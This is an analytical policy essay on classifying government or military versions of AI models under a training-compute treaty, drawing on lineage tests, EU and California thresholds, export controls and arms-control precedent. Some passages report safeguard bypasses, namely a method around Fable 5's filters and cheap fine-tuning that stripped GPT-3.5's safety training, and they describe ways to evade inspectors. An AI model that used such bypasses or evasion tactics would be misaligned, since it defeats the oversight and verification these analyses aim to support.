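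However, *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspected model or its interface to evade the test. A ministry that wanted to hide its model's origin could filter out the inspectors' questions. Ordinary safeguards might also interfere with the test. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If inspectors used such requests to compare Fable with another model, they would be testing Opus, and they would not know it unless they saw the notice that Anthropic shows its users.

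Training records are the most direct evidence because they can show which weights a run started from, what data it used and how long it lasted. They would also be the best way to discover distillation. The Commission's approach would produce a chain of such records, because the original provider documents the base model and a downstream modifier documents any large enough change, including new data sources. The company or ministry writes these records itself, so they may be unreliable. Inspectors could test them by rerunning a short stretch of training from one saved checkpoint to see whether it led to the next, and could use the test on weights to check the claimed parent.

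### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos under export controls

In June 2026 the US government had to deal with two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the current 5.2 pair. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Mythos as the same model without Fable's safety filters. In more than 95 percent of sessions the filters never intervened, and Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

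Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry filters but kept the cybersecurity filters. It called this version Fable 5 in one passage of its launch post and Mythos 5 in another, so a product name can be a poor guide to which model a version came from.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both products for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

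The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos users did not need such a method, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. Restricting Mythos as well makes more sense if the government was concerned about the capability the two products shared, but this is only an inference, because the letter gave no detailed reasons.

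Lutnick did not write a general lineage rule either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as covering "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Because the letter identified these two products by name, a third product with the same weights and a new name would arguably have fallen outside its wording.

Two weeks later the government treated the products differently. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so for several days approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

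The permission for Mythos depended on who would use it, not on safeguards alone. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable, which anyone could use, and the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day.

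The government's choice of what to control probably made this separation easier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first to control an AI model itself instead of its weights or source code. If the order had controlled the weights, Fable and Mythos would have been a single item, and the government would have had to write the permission in terms of users and safeguards.

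The order also raised the question of whether receiving a model's outputs counts as receiving the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay expects the government to argue that it does, because users could distil the model from its answers. The essay is sceptical because, under American export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, is not an export, even though the recipient could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good argument against treating everyone who could distil a model as if they had received it, but it does not apply to a treaty rule that covers only student models that a developer has actually trained.

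The episode is a weak precedent because the controls lasted 18 days and an Anthropic customer challenged their legal basis in court. It does show that a government can include two versions in the same rule and set different conditions for each. Lutnick's second letter called both products "Covered Models" but relaxed the rules for only one.

### The lineage test and the five degrees of change

The table applies the Commission's rule to government versions. Degree 5 has two rows because training an existing model further and starting a new one have different results. The last column is an inference from the kinds of evidence described above.

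| Degree | If the company makes the change | If the ministry makes it independently | Best evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosting | Same model | Same model | Matching hashes |
| 2. Instructions or terms | Same model | Same model | Matching hashes |
| 3. Outside safeguards | Same model | Same model | Matching hashes |
| 4. Fine-tuning | Same model | Usually the same model | A test on the weights, or training records |
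| 5a. Large-scale training of an existing model | Same model | A new model if the change is large enough | Training records, checked against the weights |
| 5b. A new base model | New model | New model | Records of the starting weights and the training data |

The lineage test works best for degrees 1 to 3, where there is little to dispute because the weights have not changed. The test is equally clear when the company fine-tunes the model, but outsiders can apply it only if they know the parent model. A treaty would have to require companies to name the parent model, which Anthropic has not done for Claude Gov.

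At degree 5b, the company could truthfully say that a defence model had no civilian parent. A strict lineage test would then leave the model's status open, even if the company had built it with the same engineers, chips and methods as its public models. Distillation is the only link the test might still catch.

### Whether the test covers too much

The usual objection to a lineage test is that a model would keep its inherited status however much it was retrained. A ministry might retrain a civilian base model on classified material for five years, using three times the compute of the original run. Most of the model's training would then be military, but it would still have civilian status. The Commission accepts a version of this objection. It makes large downstream modifiers responsible for their own models partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive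 changes will affect systemic risk.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the difficulty worse. A foreign army could retrain one without telling its developer. The result would descend from a civilian model, but the developer could not report a training run it didn't know about. The duty to report would have to fall on the army. The Commission's guidelines suggest a sensible limit on that duty, since they require someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model to document only the modification.

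If the treaty adds up the training compute of a whole model family, a company could also break the cap even though every version is under it. Suppose a company makes ten specialised versions of a base model that used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and uses another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train each one. The family total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is over the cap, although no single version has used more than 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would be fairer to count only the training that contributed to each version, so that a small hospital tool would not push an unrelated defence version over the cap.

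Much of the remaining objection is to what civilian status would require. An army has good reason to refuse if the status lets foreign inspectors read its prompts or stop it from using a model during a war. A treaty that limits only training could require much less. The ministry would report which model it started from and how much compute it added, and inspectors would verify both. The training data and the model's uses could remain secret. Even this report would reveal something about the scale of a military programme, and some governments would probably refuse to provide it.

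A narrower duty does not help with the model that has had five years of military training. At some point, so little of what a model can do comes from its civilian training run that its origin is a poor reason to regulate it as civilian. A lineage test sets no such cutoff, so a treaty with a cutoff would have to measure how much training the model had received since that run.

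## How much further training would make a version a new model?

Drafters could express the cutoff for further training as a share of the original model's training compute, as in the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. They could instead use a fixed number of FLOP, as in a draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, or a running total that includes the original training, as in California's SB 53.

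The Commission's cutoff determines who takes on a provider's duties. The draft agreement's limits determine which training runs need approval and which ones governments must forbid. SB 53's total determines whether the law treats a model as a frontier model. None of these thresholds determines whether a model is military.

### The EU's one-third rule

A downstream modifier normally creates a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances and still assesses each case individually.

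People who modify a model often don't know how much compute went into training the original. The guidelines therefore set a fallback cutoff for anyone who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total is as capable as the most advanced models, and the Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

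When the original compute is known, the cutoff rises with it. Adding 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> produces a new model, but adding the same amount to one trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> does not. This is reasonable for measuring how much of a model is the modifier's own work. It works less well for a treaty that limits training, because it would allow the largest uncounted runs on the most capable base models.

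### The draft agreement's limits on each run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, uses fixed numbers instead. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, and explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Changing a model's instructions doesn't count as training, because the weights stay the same.

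Governments would have to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it began and obtain approval. They would have to ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup>. The lowest threshold is meant to spare hobbyists. Reaching it would take around a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of older models. By mid-2025, companies had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could stop anyone from retraining them on a large scale. The draft therefore treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

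The wording covers more than this purpose requires because it also counts any run after a model's pre-training as post-training. A company could lawfully pre-train a new model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but could not then give it 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though the total would stay below 10<sup>24</sup>. To limit only the retraining of older models, negotiators would have to narrow the definition.

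The draft also specifies how to count operations. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one. Under the draft, inspectors would calculate both the plain number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, and use the higher figure, so low precision would not reduce the count.

### SB 53's running total

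SB 53 counts the computing power used for a developer's later modifications along with that of the original training run, so a company can't stay under the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by splitting the work into stages. The law is less clear about later training that a ministry does itself, because it refers to modifications that "the developer" applies.

A limit on the running total of training compute can't distinguish between versions if the base model alone exceeds it. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed regulating developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If a treaty applied the same FLOP figure to the running total, every version of a base model above that figure would also exceed it,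 including a copy that a ministry had only moved to its own computers. The result would be much the same as under a lineage test.

### One model under all three rules

Suppose a company has a base model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. These are the weights that the model uses for each token, or fragment of text. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time.) Engineers commonly estimate training compute as follows:

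training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training this model takes 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, and the original run corresponds to about 42 trillion tokens.

The table shows how much training compute four changes would take and how each rule would treat them. It assumes the base model was trained before the draft agreement took effect, since the agreement would have prohibited a new training run of that size.

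| Change | Added compute | Share of the base | EU rule, if a ministry makes the change | Draft agreement | SB 53 total, if the company makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hosting or instructions | None | 0% | Same model | No training to regulate | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Fine-tuning on 5 billion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.012% | Same model | Allowed without a report | Just over 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
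| Training on 500 billion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.2% | Same model | Forbidden | 5.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A large reinforcement learning run | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40% | New model | Forbidden | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A substantial archive of intelligence reports could contain five billion tokens, which is several billion words. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their rated speed would train a model on it in about nine days, and the draft agreement would not require anyone to report the training.

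The rules differ most on the run on 500 billion tokens. It uses six times the draft's limit for post-training, but would have to be almost 28 times larger to reach a third of the base model's compute. The reinforcement learning run exceeds both thresholds. It would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly seven weeks at half speed, so it resembles a pre-training run much more than an ordinary adaptation. Even then, the total stays below SB 53's threshold.

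The EU's fallback would change these results for some ministries. A ministry that knew the base model's compute could add almost 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before making a new model. One that had no way to know or estimate it would reach the cutoff at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fifth as much. Two ministries could run the same training on the same weights and have their versions classified differently because one ministry's supplier disclosed more than the other's.

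### Which operations count in reinforcement learning

The formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model first has to generate the answers it will learn from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the company trains on every token the model generates, a quarter of the compute is used for generation.

In the example, generation would account for 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> of the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A ministry that left generation out of its count would report 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 30 percent of the base model's compute, and stay under the EU's cutoff. If it discarded half of the generated text before training, the reported share would fall to 24 percent. Whether the same run produces a new model could therefore depend on how compute is counted.

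Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative compute. The draft agreement's definition of a training run probably covers generation too, because it includes reinforcement learning as a whole, but it does not mention generation specifically. A treaty should count it explicitly. The treaty would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate answers from a separate teacher model. If it did not count this, a company could attribute much of the compute behind a defence version to another model.

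### Why a treaty might count compute anyway

Compute has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins. They have to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips first, and from these they can work out roughly how many operations the run will take. The European Commission relies on this when it requires providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

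The commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that a limit on capabilities would be preferable, but argues that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. It compares the agreement's limits with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a word such as "substantial".

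Counting operations also means that an inspector doesn't have to judge motive, such as whether a training set of shipping records is for customs officers or naval planners. This matters particularly for classified work, since a ministry that would refuse to disclose its data might still disclose the size of a run.

A compute threshold need not be conclusive. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes it has. A treaty could similarly treat a large modification as a new model unless the developer showed that the modification had added little capability. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence.

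### Small, split and padded runs

A tiny amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi bypassed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. Training the worked example's model on ten 500-token examples, five times each, would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the draft agreement's reporting threshold.

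This objection is serious if the treaty is meant to establish whether a version is safe, and Claude Gov shows that governments do buy models trained to refuse less. It is weaker if the treaty is meant to limit the advance of AI. Removing a refusal exposes an ability that the base model already had, and the original training run already counted towards the cap. The treaty can reasonably leave such a change out of a compute test as long as another rule covers safeguards.

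Developers could also divide a large run into smaller ones. The draft agreement's limits apply to each run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs. A ministry could split the 500-billion-token run into seven parts of about 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, each below the post-training limit. Inspectors would probably notice, because every part would still need their approval. To avoid the inspectors altogether, the ministry would need more than 60 parts, each starting from the weights the previous one produced.

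A relative threshold has a similar gap if each modifier compares its own work with the model it received. Suppose a ministry adds 30 percent to the base model's training compute, and a contractor then adds 30 percent to the ministry's total. Neither addition reaches a threshold of one third, but together they add 69 percent of the original compute. Counting all training since the last version that the treaty recognised as a model would close both gaps. Inspectors would then need records of all that training, including any done by contractors.

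In the EU, crossing the threshold brings duties, so a modifier has a reason to stay below it. A treaty that exempted new models made for an army from its civilian rules would give a ministry a reason to cross it. A company that needed only 20 percent of the original training compute to make a useful defence version could keep running computations until it reached 34 percent. Inspectors could confirm that the extra computations had taken place but might be unable to tell whether they had improved the model. This seems a strong reason not to let compute alone decide an exemption, since the rule would reward using more compute, which the treaty was trying to limit.

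### When better methods replace compute

Counting operations assumes that the count at least roughly tracks capability, and that link has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models since 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for capability, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms.

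The cap of 10<sup>26</sup> in this reference's first example would not affect most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but the figures do not show that every leading model is below it. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figures include reinforcement learning and called them bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is consistent with the very largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, adds Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10<sup>26</sup>.

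Fixed compute limits become looser as algorithms improve. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would achieve after three years what now takes 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. To counter this, the draft restricts research into better algorithms and lets its technical body change the thresholds. These changes can take effect temporarily without the approval of the governments in charge.

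The EU's relative threshold has the same weakness, though less obviously, because it measures retraining against the compute used for the original model, when methods may have been less efficient. Suppose a ministry retrained a two-year-old model using 5 percent of its original compute. If methods had become nine times as efficient in the meantime, and the gain applied to post-training as well, the retraining would be equivalent to 45 percent at the old efficiency. The ministry would have made a very different model while using far less compute than the EU's threshold of one third.

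Kaplan's post also includes evidence about what later training can do. It compares models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, and by their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137.

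Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies pace their work using common limits based partly on pre-training loss. A treaty could not use pre-training loss to classify a government version, because fine-tuning a copy for an army does not change the base model's loss.

The comparison leaves out the compute used in each model's later training, so it can't show whether o3 would have crossed the EU's one-third line. Companies rarely publish how they split compute between pre-training and later training, and the statements they have made vary widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. Earlier that year, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as being at pre-training scale. A defence version retrained in DeepSeek's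 proportions might fall well short of a third, while one retrained in xAI's would far exceed it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress comes from outside pre-training. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. This measures improvement, not the share of compute, and Ivanov doubts how well it applies to closed models. But it suggests that a treaty that counted only pre-training would miss a large part of what makes newer versions better.

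Lowering the thresholds would help for a while. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, a tenth of SB 53's. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic also suggests that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

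### Who could audit a classified run

Any compute test needs someone to check how much compute was used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed recent plan for doing this inside a company. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used, who ran it, and the code and data involved. For jobs in which a model answers questions, it would also record which model ran and whether the answers were later used in training. A third-party auditor would check the company's published totals.

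For a modified model, the essential records would probably be:

- hashes of the weights at the start and end of the run, and of some checkpoints in between
- the number and type of chips, the hours they ran and the numerical precision they used
- the model's active parameters and the number of tokens it processed
- any separate jobs that generated or graded training data
- earlier modifications to the same weights

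The auditor can calculate the compute from these records in two ways. The formula gives 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the run on 500 billion tokens, which 10,000 H100s could finish in about 34 hours at half speed. If the log showed the same chips working on the run for ten days, they could have performed seven times as many operations, and the ministry would have to explain what else it had used them for.

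Dean and Larsen designed their system to show how a company divides its compute between improving models and other work, so it is less suited to finding a single run. They judge that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, and that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the error is large. A company with 100,000 H100s running at half speed performs roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, and 6 percent of that is almost twice the compute used to train the base model in the worked example. One of the loopholes they worry about most is compute outside the company's records, which would include a defence ministry's cluster.

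Outside auditors have had trouble publishing their evidence even when the work was unclassified. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received a high level of access from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Neither arrangement was designed to let an outsider inspect a classified training run.

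A government could have its own cleared auditors examine the records and report only whether the run had crossed the threshold. That would protect the data, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the report. The draft agreement instead requires outside inspection, with no general military exemption. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and staff of the treaty's technical body would have supervised access to all the code and training data. The commentary explicitly includes classified data. The safeguards are logged access, protection against copying, and a ban on inspectors removing storage devices. Neither the Pentagon nor Beijing seems likely to let an international official read its intelligence reports on those terms.

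The draft asks for this much partly because inspectors must also check which training methods a developer uses. A treaty that only counted operations could leave the data sealed. For a small site, inspectors might not need to examine the run. Running at full rated speed for a year, 500 H100s could perform only about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> 16-bit operations, just under a third of those used to train the example's base model. About 250 chips could perform as many operations if the ministry used 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. If inspectors had counted the chips and could be sure that nobody had added more or sent the work elsewhere, they would know that the site could not have crossed the EU's line that year.

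A large site is much harder to check, because an army with many users needs thousands of chips just to answer their questions. Inspectors would have to work out how much of that capacity had gone into training. Reinforcement learning makes this especially difficult, because a model generating answers to learn from uses chips in much the same way as a model answering an analyst's questions.

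## Can a version be classified by what it is for or what it can do?

Even a perfect count of training compute would not show whether a model is military. A function test tries to determine this directly, but "military" can refer to a model's declared purpose, its user, the work it does, or the work it could do. These usually match for a missile's guidance software, because an army ordered it, runs it and can do little else with it, but they often differ for a general-purpose model.

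### Payroll, targeting and disaster relief

Suppose a defence ministry uses an unmodified commercial model both to answer soldiers' questions about their pay and to help choose targets. Suppose also that an intelligence service has a model that a company fine-tuned for it on satellite photographs and intercepted messages. After an earthquake, the service lends this model to a civilian relief agency, which uses it to find blocked roads.

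| Test | Payroll | Targeting | Disaster relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Civilian if the ministry declares "payroll", military if it declares "defence administration" | Military | Military when the company trained it, civilian if the agency declares a new purpose |
| User | Military | Military | Civilian |
| Actual use | Civilian | Military | Civilian |
| Capability | Military, because the same weights can help choose targets | Military | Military, because lending the model did not change it |

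In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines. Steene and Jenks (2023), who both worked for the US defence department, read its term "military AI capabilities" as including systems for payroll, accounting and promotions. Steene had helped to develop the declaration. This broad definition makes sense there because it brings more systems under the guidelines, but in a treaty that exempted military AI, it would release more systems from the rules.

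A capability test would exempt even more models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. In at least one category of weapons or military equipment, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data under ITAR. Nobody built anything to check that the information was accurate, so this is only a proof of concept. But if public chatbots already have some military capability, a treaty that exempted every model with such a capability would exempt every frontier model.

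The tests also become usable at different times. A ministry can declare a purpose before a training run begins. Inspectors can measure capability only once there is a model to test, and can observe its users and uses only after delivery. A cap on training applies before the run, so it could use only the declared purpose.

Classification by use is also difficult when a model has both military and civilian uses. Suppose a defense ministry's 200,000 employees each ask a model one payroll question a month, and its targeting staff send the same model 1,000 requests. Targeting would account for about 0.5 percent of requests, so a rule based on main use would classify the model as civilian. If any military use were enough for an exemption, the ministry could exempt a payroll system by asking it a single military question. The AI Act prevents this with the word "exclusively", but a similar rule in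 a treaty would classify the model used for targeting as civilian as long as it also handled payroll.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention judges purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers substances that have both peaceful and military uses. Armies used chlorine as a choking agent in the First World War, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, says in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is developed, produced, stockpiled or used for a purpose the convention allows. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies to every toxic chemical, including those invented after the negotiators drew up their lists.

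Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical is permitted depends on how it is used, not only on who uses it. The text published by the OPCW allows military purposes that don't depend on a chemical's toxic properties, so an army may keep a poisonous rocket fuel. It also allows police to use tear gas against a riot but bans its use as a method of warfare.

A rule about intentions would be easy to abuse if it relied only on what a government said. The convention therefore also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, describes this requirement as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element.

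For a government variant, "type" might mean the training data and "quantity" the training compute. Suppose a ministry declares that a model is only for reading intercepted radio messages in three languages, but most of its training data is computer code and general web text. Inspectors could reasonably doubt the declaration even if they knew only the broad composition of the data. A treaty could also draw on the convention's treatment of military purposes and exempt an army's model only if its purpose was distinctively military, such as planning operations or analysing intelligence. A model used for payroll would then stay under the civilian rules.

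But the quantity check would be much weaker for AI. A ministry could declare "intelligence analysis" as a model's purpose, and almost any amount of general training would be consistent with that, because a model that knows more and reasons better is a better analyst. Quantities of chemicals are informative partly because an attack uses them up, so a large stock suggests plans for large attacks, whereas one copy of a model's weights can serve any number of analysts.

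The Chemical Weapons Convention's default is more useful. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose, so a vague purpose does not help the holder. A treaty that exempts defence work could similarly treat every training run as civilian unless the defence ministry showed a specific military purpose that was consistent with the data and compute used.

### What "specially designed" means in US export controls

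American export controls take into account how a product was developed. Many entries on the control lists cover items "specially designed" for some purpose. The arms-export definition of that term, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, first covers a wide range of items and then excludes some of them. It covers software whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled function or level of performance. It also covers any software for use in or with a defence article, which would include a great many ordinary products without the exclusions.

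One release covers software that matches something already in use with an unlisted product, if that product is or was in production. Others cover software developed for both listed and unlisted products, and general-purpose software developed with no particular product in mind.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) use a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft to illustrate the first of these releases, as it appears in the similar rules for dual-use goods. The pump is still equivalent to the original if a manufacturer changes its shape only to fit inside a military aircraft, but not if the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure.

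For software, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "fit" as the ability to connect with another item, and "performance capability" as how effectively the software does its job. A company that moved a commercial model to a classified network and connected it to a ministry's databases would mainly change its fit. Anthropic says Claude Gov is better at understanding intelligence documents, and fine-tuning that produced such an improvement would change a model's performance capability. If a treaty borrowed this distinction, rehosted versions would stay civilian and many fine-tuned ones could count as military. A version with the same weights but fewer filters would be harder to classify, because it does some things that the public version blocks.

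Even a fine-tuned version might be released if the company had developed it for civilian agencies too. The company would need documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans. Under this release, it would not matter whether the Pentagon was the first or biggest customer.

The regulations also distinguish what an item is designed for from what it can do. A garage door opener could in principle send a signal to an explosive charge, but it is not "specially designed" to do so, because its range is shorter and its encoding simpler than a detonator needs. The bureau's missile technology rules define "capable of" to cover anything suitable for a purpose, even if nobody configured or modified it for that use. A frontier model is "capable of" a huge range of military tasks in this sense. "Specially designed" is the more promising phrase for a treaty, because applying it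 means examining what the retraining added.

But drafters could not copy the definition unchanged, because the incentives are different. An exporter normally wants its product released from control, so the two releases based on a product's development history require documentary evidence, and a product without it stays controlled. Under a defence carve-out, a company would want the military label. If the export rule applied, the company could get that label by not keeping records of its civilian plans. The treaty would have to require documents from whoever claimed that a version was military.

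### Why arms control is harder for some technologies

Inspectors would have to apply whichever definition the drafters chose. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why this is feasible for some technologies and not for others, based on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

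When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely integrated, a close inspection of one thing is likely to reveal secrets about many others. The inspections needed to verify a treaty are then the ones governments have most reason to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
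|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles of this kind | Aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements with restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: no lasting limits |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides later agreed on limits.

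Vaynman and Volpe checked the theory against 24 weapons technologies and found almost no agreements in the dead zone. They expect AI to fall there and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. That prediction deserves some caution because it extends the theory beyond the evidence they collected. They describe AI as an enabling technology, but their cases include only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and deliberately leave out technologies that merely support other weapons.

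They were also thinking of limits on military technology. A treaty that capped civilian training would send most of its inspectors to companies, where they would be less likely to come across military secrets. The same problem would arise again when inspectors tried to check whether a training run that a ministry called military was really exempt.

### Where civilian and military models differ

Hickey applies this theory to foundation models, his term for large general-purpose models, and considers four parts of their development and use. Military and civilian inputs are the hardest to tell apart. Algorithms reveal very little about a developer's intentions, and general training data doesn't reveal much more. Fine-tuning data reveals more because it is smaller and more specialised. An inspector would learn more from labelled photographs of missile launchers than from the trillions of words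 used in pre-training. Hickey thinks compute is the most promising input to monitor, but the same chips can be used to model the climate or simulate a war.

As models improve, their capabilities become a weaker guide to whether they are for military or civilian use, because skills such as long-term planning are useful to both a general and a supermarket chain. Outsiders are also unsure what a rival's model can do, since armed forces test their models in secret, while companies often test civilian ones in public.

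The system around the model offers more clues. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable, because a missile battery is recognizable whatever software it runs. Software is in between. Hickey also writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. The payroll case suggests that this test is too simple for a treaty, although the user's identity may be all that a foreign intelligence service can find out.

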